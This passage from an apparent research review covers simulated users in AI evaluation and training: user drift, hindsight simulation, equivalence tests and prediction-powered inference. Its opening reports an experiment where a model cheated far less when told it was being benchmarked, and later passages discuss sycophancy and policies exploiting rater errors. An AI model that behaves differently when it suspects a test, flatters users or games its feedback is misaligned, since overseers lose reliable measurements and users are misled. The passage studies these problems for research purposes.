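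*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which models had an opportunity to cheat on a task. In some runs, the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. This line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The results, which peralice calls very tentative, show that a recent model can behave differently when told it is being tested, but not that it would identify a simulated user without help.

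If a model did respond this strongly to simulated users, it could greatly affect a study's results. Suppose it cheats 34% of the time when it believes a user is real and 7% when it suspects a simulation. If it became suspicious in half of the simulated conversations, the measured cheating rate would be about 20%.

Different behaviour with simulated users would not alone prove that a model recognises them. The assistants in *PRISM-X* were more sycophantic with simulated users, but they may have been responding to the users' tone and choice of topics. For a better test, researchers could take real conversations and rewrite the user's messages in a simulator's style without changing their content. They could then ask the model whether each user was real, and test separately whether its behaviour changed. They could also rewrite simulated messages to sound like real ones, to check that any difference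 came from the style and not from the rewriting.

### When a model can simulate outcomes for its own training

Despite these problems, Liang and colleagues argue that a model can sometimes contribute safely to its own reward. In *RLHS*, the shopping study in which customers rated a chatbot after learning how their purchase had turned out, they argue that a model can safely simulate the outcome of its own advice if the simulation does not depend on the output being rated.

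An immediate rating depends on the customer's belief about the product, which the chatbot can influence. A hindsight rating instead depends on a prediction of what the product is like, made by a separate world model that is not given the conversation. The chatbot can still affect which TV the customer buys, but it can't affect whether the world model predicts that the TV has 8K.

The world model may make mistakes, but a persuasive sales pitch cannot create new ones. Liang and colleagues therefore think the assistant's own model can serve as the world model. They tested this by training Llama-2-7B with PPO, using either the much larger Llama-3.1-70B or the assistant's own model to simulate outcomes. Both scales in the table run from −1 to 1.

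| Feedback used in training | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate, with no simulated outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight from Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight from the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The assistant's own model simulated outcomes less accurately than the larger model, but it still produced 93% as much improvement in true utility. Ratings were also much closer to true utility than with immediate feedback.

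This supports using a model to simulate outcomes, but not using it to rate its own answers. The comparison changed only the world model, so Llama-3.1-70B apparently still played the customer who gave the feedback. The outcomes were also unusually easy to simulate, because a list of features determined whether a product met the customer's requirement. A small model might predict the results of medical or financial advice much less accurately.

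An independent simulation can still be wrong. If the world model consistently overrates one product, the chatbot can earn high ratings by steering customers towards it, without influencing the world model. In the best-of-16 example, selection favoured answers with large errors even though the error was independent of the human rating. Williams and colleagues built a simulation with this kind of flaw, an advice scenario where risky choices always turned out well.

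The conversation can affect the rating even when it doesn't affect the simulated outcome. The dishwasher customer, for example, never learned that a cheaper model would also have been suitable. Liang and colleagues call this limited information partial hindsight. Their alternative, oracle hindsight, gives the customer full information about the outcome. This would expose the omission, but people rarely have full information in real life.

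Some consequences may also appear only after the simulation ends. For example, a chatbot that encourages gambling could look helpful if the simulation covers a pleasant evening but not the debts that follow. Liang and colleagues prove that, if later rewards count for less, the possible error from stopping early shrinks as the simulation covers more steps. If each step counts for 90% as much as the one before and rewards range from 0 to 1, stopping at step 10 could still misstate the difference between two policies by about 3.1 points, out of a possible 10.

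The condition is hardest to meet when the conversation changes the outcome that matters. A sales chatbot cannot change a TV's resolution by describing it, but a therapy chatbot can change how a user feels, what they believe and whether they return to a habit. A world model would have to read the conversation to predict those effects, but then it could be misled by the same persuasive language as the simulated user.

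## Statistical limits of simulated experiments and corrections from human data

A short persona leaves most of a person's traits unstated, so the language model simulating the user fills them in using clues from the conversation. If two assistants talk differently, the model can give the same persona different traits with each one. A comparison between the assistants then becomes partly a comparison between their users.

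### Why identical personas are not a randomised experiment

In a randomised experiment, people are assigned to one of two assistants at random. The two groups have similar traits on average, so any systematic difference in satisfaction comes from the assistants. Giving both assistants the same personas seems even better, because the two groups start out identical.

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that the groups do not stay identical. They imagine a 30-year-old man talking to two health coaches, one who discusses exercise in technical terms and one who discusses it in general terms. The persona doesn't specify his fitness, so a model that continues each conversation plausibly may write him as a serious athlete with the first coach and a less active man with the second. A real man's fitness would not depend on the coach's vocabulary. This is user drift,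 in which the experimental condition changes the simulated user's implied identity.

The model makes this inference because it learned from records of ordinary life, where athletes are more likely than other people to have technical conversations about exercise. The inference helps the model predict text but undermines the experiment.

Let A be the treatment, Y the outcome, L the traits stated in the persona and X the person's full set of traits. If people come in distinct types, the average outcome in a simulated experiment is:

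E[Y | A = a, L] = Σ E[Y | A = a, X = x, L] × P(X = x | A = a, L)

The average outcome under treatment a is the sum, over all types of user, of each type's average outcome under a multiplied by its share of the users. In a randomised experiment, that share is P(X = x | L), which is the same for every treatment, but in the simulation it depends on the treatment.

Suppose easily pleased users are satisfied 90% of the time and other users 50% of the time, whichever assistant they talk to.

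| | Old assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Implied share of easily pleased users | 50% | 70% |
| Satisfaction among easily pleased users | 90% | 90% |
| Satisfaction among other users | 50% | 50% |
| Overall satisfaction | 70% | 78% |

The new assistant seems to raise satisfaction by 8 points, but it doesn't change anyone's satisfaction. Running more simulated conversations would only give a more precise estimate of the same false effect.

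Drift can also hide a real effect. If the new assistant made both types of user 8 points more satisfied but reduced the implied share of easily pleased users to 30%, overall satisfaction would stay at 70%. Lin and colleagues show that the real effect equals the observed effect minus the average bias from drift, which can be positive or negative.

Drift is a change in something about the simulated user that the assistant could not have altered, such as age, upbringing or past experience. A change in mood may instead be part of the assistant's effect, since a friendly assistant may put a real person in a better mood.

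In a training experiment, the policy is the treatment, and it changes every round. As a chatbot becomes more indulgent, the language model may start simulating users who like indulgence, so ratings could rise even if no fixed group of users would rate the chatbot more highly. The therapy experiment limited this risk by stating the user's preference in the rating prompt. When the rater has only a short persona, the preferences it simulates can shift more.

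### Checking traits that should not change

Lin and colleagues looked for drift by asking simulated users about negative control outcomes, which are traits that the treatment should not affect, such as race, citizenship and political party. If 40% of one assistant's simulated users say they are Democrats but 60% of the other's do, the two groups have come to represent different people.

The researchers measured the difference with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. It is 0 when the two groups have identical shares and 1 when they have no category in common. In the example, with everyone else in a single category, the distance is (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2.

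Three experiments tested six models. In a survey, simulated Americans read a statement for or against making border enforcement a priority, then said how important it was to reduce illegal immigration. In the other two, an assistant recommending a book or a film was instructed to discuss it either positively or negatively, and the simulated user said how likely they were to read or watch it. The starting personas specified only age and sex.

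In many of the models, traits that were supposed to stay fixed differed substantially between conditions. Two small models showed very little difference in the film experiment, and Lin and colleagues suggest that capable models may drift more because they are better at inferring what kind of person would have a particular conversation. But the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, drifted most in the survey, so the evidence is mixed.

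Two random samples rarely match exactly, so a distance above zero does not prove drift. For a trait that splits users evenly into two groups, chance alone produces an average distance of about 0.10 with 30 conversations per condition, which is how many most models had for each persona. With five conversations per condition, as Gemini 3 Flash had, the average is about 0.25.

The choice of trait matters too. Opinions on other policies also served as negative controls in the survey, but one of the border statements mentioned national security, which might lead a real reader to give terrorism a higher priority. A shift in that answer could therefore be a real effect of the statement, unlike a shift in race.

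### Adding traits to the persona

To reduce drift, Lin and colleagues stated more of the person's traits in advance:

1. They ran both conditions and asked the simulated users a further question about themselves, such as how often they attended religious services.
2. For each persona, they picked one of the answers at random from the two conditions combined.
3. They added that answer to the persona in both conditions and ran the experiment again from the beginning.
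4. They repeated this with more questions, checking the negative controls each time.

The first questions covered general demographics and religion. Later questions were about the experiment's topic, such as whether the person worked in an industry that employs many immigrants.

In the survey, drift fell over the full procedure. Region, income, education and marital status initially increased it in several models, but it fell with religion and the topic-specific questions. In the book and film experiments, drift fell for many models but hardly changed for some, mainly GPT-OSS-20B. The measured treatment effects shifted during the early rounds and then levelled off, which suggests that drift had been distorting them.

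This is promising, but the study had no human results for the same treatments, so it can't show whether the estimates became more accurate. Part of the fall in measured drift may also be an artefact, because a fuller persona tends to make a model's answers more predictable, which brings two random samples closer together. If 95% of answers are the same, the distance expected by chance is about 0.04 instead of 0.10. The added traits can also change the whole simulated population, so that the two conditions match each other but no longer represent the people the researcher wanted to study.

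### Realistic answers with inaccurate effects

Comparing simulated answers with real ones does not reliably reveal errors in treatment effects. The climate experiment mentioned earlier compared 11 interventions, such as writing a letter to future generations, with no intervention. Li and Ji had three small models play each participant.

The models' answers were about as accurate as those of two regressions fitted to human data. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average error was 24 to 26 points for the models and 23 to 24 for the regressions. But the models' estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 points, roughly twice the regressions' error.

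Choosing a prompt for its realism usually made the estimated effects less accurate. The prompt that produced the most realistic answers showed the model how six similar people had responded. Compared with the basic prompt, it increased the error in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's estimates of how people would act, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another prompt asked the model to reason from the person's values and beliefs to their likely response. It reduced the error in eight of nine combinations but did not consistently make the answers more realistic, so a researcher looking for realism could easily have rejected it.

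Li and Ji think the models tie behaviour too closely to attitudes. Among people, belief in climate change correlated at only 0.11 with how much they did in a task that funded tree planting, compared with 0.39 in GPT-4o mini's simulated data. A model that ties the two too closely will misjudge an intervention that changes people's beliefs but not their behaviour.

That explanation is incomplete, because prompting for reasoning raised the correlation to 0.75 and still gave the best effect estimates. The three models are also small and fairly old.

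A simulated average can also look realistic when the experiment provides little information about the treatment's effect. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (Nakajima, 2026) reports a repeated game in which 16 GPT-4.1 personas could cooperate or betray each other. Average cooperation fell within a preset reference range in three of four versions and narrowly missed it in the fourth. Raising the chance of another round from 10% to 90% increased cooperation by about 8 points, but the confidence intervals ran from roughly −18 to +33 points.

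Each persona played six games per condition and usually made similar choices each time. By one rough estimate, the 96 games in each condition contained about as much information as 17 independent games. Rerunning a small set of personas therefore provides much less information than running the same number of games with different personas.

### What a matched effect proves

A researcher can instead compare the simulated and human effects directly with an equivalence test. The researcher sets a margin in advance, such as 0.10 standard deviations, and the simulation passes if the 90% confidence interval for the difference between the effects lies entirely within that margin.

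Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, point out that a simulation can pass this test without responding to the treatment at all. They compare it with a zero reference, which always predicts no effect. If b is the human effect and SE is its standard error, the zero reference passes whenever:

|b| + 1.645 × SE < margin

The formula contains nothing from the simulation, so a researcher can calculate the result before running one.

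Shao and colleagues reconstructed an experiment that told American participants that 79% of Americans think people should try to fight global warming. The message raised participants' intention to speak up about the issue by 0.007 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.028. The effect plus 1.645 standard errors is 0.053, so the zero reference, which predicts no effect, passes at a margin of 0.10. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed with an effect of 0.028, but two smaller models also passed with effects in the wrong direction.

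The same message had a much larger effect on people's beliefs about other Americans' views, moving them by 0.351 standard deviations, compared with 0.065 for Sonnet's simulated people. Sonnet did reproduce the pattern that people who had underestimated support the most also changed the most. But because Sonnet matched the effect on intentions, checking intentions alone would not have revealed that its simulated people barely updated their beliefs. Shao and colleagues chose to emphasise the comparison of beliefs after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than their planned tests.

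They also reanalysed GPT-4's predictions for 156 comparisons from a collection of survey experiments. The predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.81. The table shows how many predictions passed at a margin of 0.20 standard deviations.

| Prediction | Comparisons passed |
|---|---|
| Always zero | 72 |
| GPT-4 | 58 |
| Both | 42 |
| GPT-4 only | 16 |
| GPT-4 only, expected if its predictions were random noise around zero | 1.6 |

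GPT-4 passed in fewer cases than a rule that ignores the treatment. The 16 cases where only GPT-4 passed are better evidence than the pass count that its predictions responded to the treatments, and the high correlation also supports this. Rescaling GPT-4's predictions with results from the other experiments increased its passes from 58 to 76, so some of its errors were in the size of the effects rather than their order.

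A human study can also be too small to validate any simulation. Adding simulated people does not reduce the uncertainty in the human result, so an independent simulation cannot pass at a margin below 1.645 times that result's standard error. With two equal groups, a margin of 0.10 standard deviations requires about 540 people per group, and a margin of 0.20 requires about 136. The shopping study by Liang and colleagues had about 100 people per chatbot, too few even for the 0.20 margin.

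The most useful human benchmark for research on manipulation is one in which people clearly responded to the tactic. If they barely responded, a simulated target that never responds to anything will appear to match them.

### Correcting simulated answers with human ones

Researchers can use human and simulated answers together. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two approaches. One is to show that a model's answers resemble people's in some cases and then use the model alone in others. The other is to collect human answers in the study itself and use them to correct the simulated ones.

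Hullman and colleagues consider the first approach useful for exploring ideas but too weak to confirm them. They cite a demonstration in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, but a regression using them was biased by about 30%. The regression's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when the model's errors are related to the variable the researcher is studying, as they are with user drift.

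Prediction-powered inference is one method for the second approach. Suppose a researcher wants to know how people would rate a chatbot's conversations. People rate a random sample of n conversations, and the stand-in rates the same ones plus a much larger number, N, from the same source. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, estimate the average human rating as:

estimate = H̄ₙ + λ(S̄_N − S̄ₙ)

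Here H̄ₙ is the average human rating in the small sample, S̄ₙ is the stand-in's average rating in that sample, and S̄_N is its average in the large one. The number λ sets the weight given to the simulated ratings.

The original method sets λ to 1. Suppose people approve of 62% of 200 conversations, while the stand-in approves of 75% of the same 200 and 72% of 10,000 others. The stand-in's approval rate on the 200 is 13 points too high, so the researcher subtracts 13 points from 72% and gets 59%.

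We can also read this calculation as an adjustment to the human figure. The stand-in rated the small sample 3 points higher than the large one, which suggests that those 200 conversations were slightly better than usual, so the human figure falls from 62% to 59%. With λ = 0.5, it would fall only to 60.5%, and with λ = 0, the stand-in would have no effect on it.

The method can work even if the stand-in is inaccurate. If its ratings are too high by the same amount in both samples, the error cancels out. A poor stand-in makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as the method's assumptions hold.

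### What a stand-in is worth

The tuned version chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible:

λ* = Cov(H, S) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(S)]

The covariance, Cov(H, S), measures how much human and simulated ratings rise and fall together, and Var(S) measures how much the simulated ratings vary. If the two are unrelated, λ is zero and the simulated ratings don't affect the estimate.

If simulated ratings are unlimited and have a correlation of ρ with the human ratings, the tuned estimate from n people is as precise as an estimate from human ratings alone with n/(1 − ρ²) people. If both kinds of rating also vary equally, the untuned estimate (λ = 1) is as precise as one from human ratings alone with n/[2(1 − ρ)] people.

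| Correlation between person and stand-in | What 200 people are worth, tuned | What 200 people are worth, untuned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 208 | 125 |
| 0.4 | 238 | 167 |
| 0.5 | 267 | 200 |
| 0.6 | 313 | 250 |
| 0.8 | 556 | 500 |

At a correlation of 0.2, the untuned correction loses as much precision as dropping 75 people would, because the stand-in's ratings add more noise than they remove. More generally, *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the simulated sample is much larger than the human one, the untuned method is worse than using human data alone if Var(S) is greater than 2Cov(H, S). If human and simulated ratings have equal variance, this happens when their correlation is below 0.5.

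Tuning removes this problem in large samples, but the researcher has to estimate λ from the human data. According to *No Free Lunch* (2025), even the tuned method can do worse than using the human data alone if the correlation is too low for the sample size. For normally distributed data, Song and colleagues give the threshold as 1/√(n − 2). The threshold is 0.07 with 200 people but 0.24 with 20, so adding a weakly correlated model can make the estimate from a very small study worse.

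The gain also depends on the number of simulated ratings. At a correlation of 0.8, 200 people would be as informative as about 478 people with 2,000 simulated ratings, and about 556 with an unlimited number.

The relevant correlation is between individual ratings, not averages. GPT-4o predicted individual rankings poorly in PRISM-X, so the lower rows of the table are probably optimistic for this kind of stand-in. Hullman and colleagues report similarly small gains. In one study of moral dilemmas, combining 10,000 human decisions with 100,000 simulated ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions, about what the formula predicts for a correlation of 0.35. In two large surveys, the gain was at most 14%.

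Larger gains are possible when the model has informative details about each person. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) uses a related method in which a language model predicts participants' outcomes, and the analysis uses those predictions to adjust for chance differences between the groups. In the best setting, this improved precision as much as recruiting nearly 50% more participants.

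### Correcting an experiment

A researcher can correct a treatment effect by correcting the average in each condition separately and then subtracting one from the other. This also removes bias from user drift. In the earlier example, simulated satisfaction was 70% with one assistant and 78% with the other. If people were equally satisfied with both, a large enough human sample in each condition would show that simulated satisfaction was 8 points too high for the second assistant relative to the first, and the correction would remove the false effect.

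Correcting for drift requires people in both conditions. If the correction were measured only with the old assistant, the drift would look like a real improvement. People also have to be assigned to the conditions at random, or differences between the human groups could create a new bias.

The method also needs people to rate a representative sample of the conversations. If they rate only short ones, researchers cannot tell how wrong the stand-in is about long ones. Song and colleagues also warn against using the same human data to train the stand-in and to measure its errors. If a researcher uses the same 200 human ratings for both, the errors will look too small and the confidence interval will be too narrow. Using separate ratings for each avoids this.

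If a simulated user wrote the messages, the corrected ratings estimate how people would rate conversations with simulated users, not how they would rate their own. The correction also moves the estimate towards human ratings, which can be wrong. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, evaluators approved wrong answers, and even a perfect correction would have reproduced those approvals. That suits a study of what people reward, but a study of whether people were misled also needs a separate measure of correctness.

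### Why correction cannot repair training

People have to rate answers from the trained policy, because training favours answers that the stand-in overrates. In the best-of-16 example, the stand-in overrated the winning answers, but a correction measured before selection would have been zero. If training continues after people have rated the answers, the researcher needs new human ratings.

Correcting the average rating also does little to improve training. If a stand-in overrates every conversation by the same amount, the correction leaves the ranking unchanged, so the policy learns the same thing. If the stand-in overrates only flattering conversations, the ranking is wrong, but correcting the average does not show which conversations to rank lower.

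Hullman and colleagues describe a different kind of correction, which predicts the stand-in's error for each answer. A researcher could use it during training to lower the scores of flattering replies. However, the researcher would need to collect new human ratings as the policy changed, and the policy could learn to exploit any errors the correction missed.

After training, no statistical method can correct the feedback the policy received, because each round of training built on the one before. Researchers can estimate how much people like the finished policy by asking them to rate it, but to find out what the policy would have learned from people, they have to train it again with human feedback.
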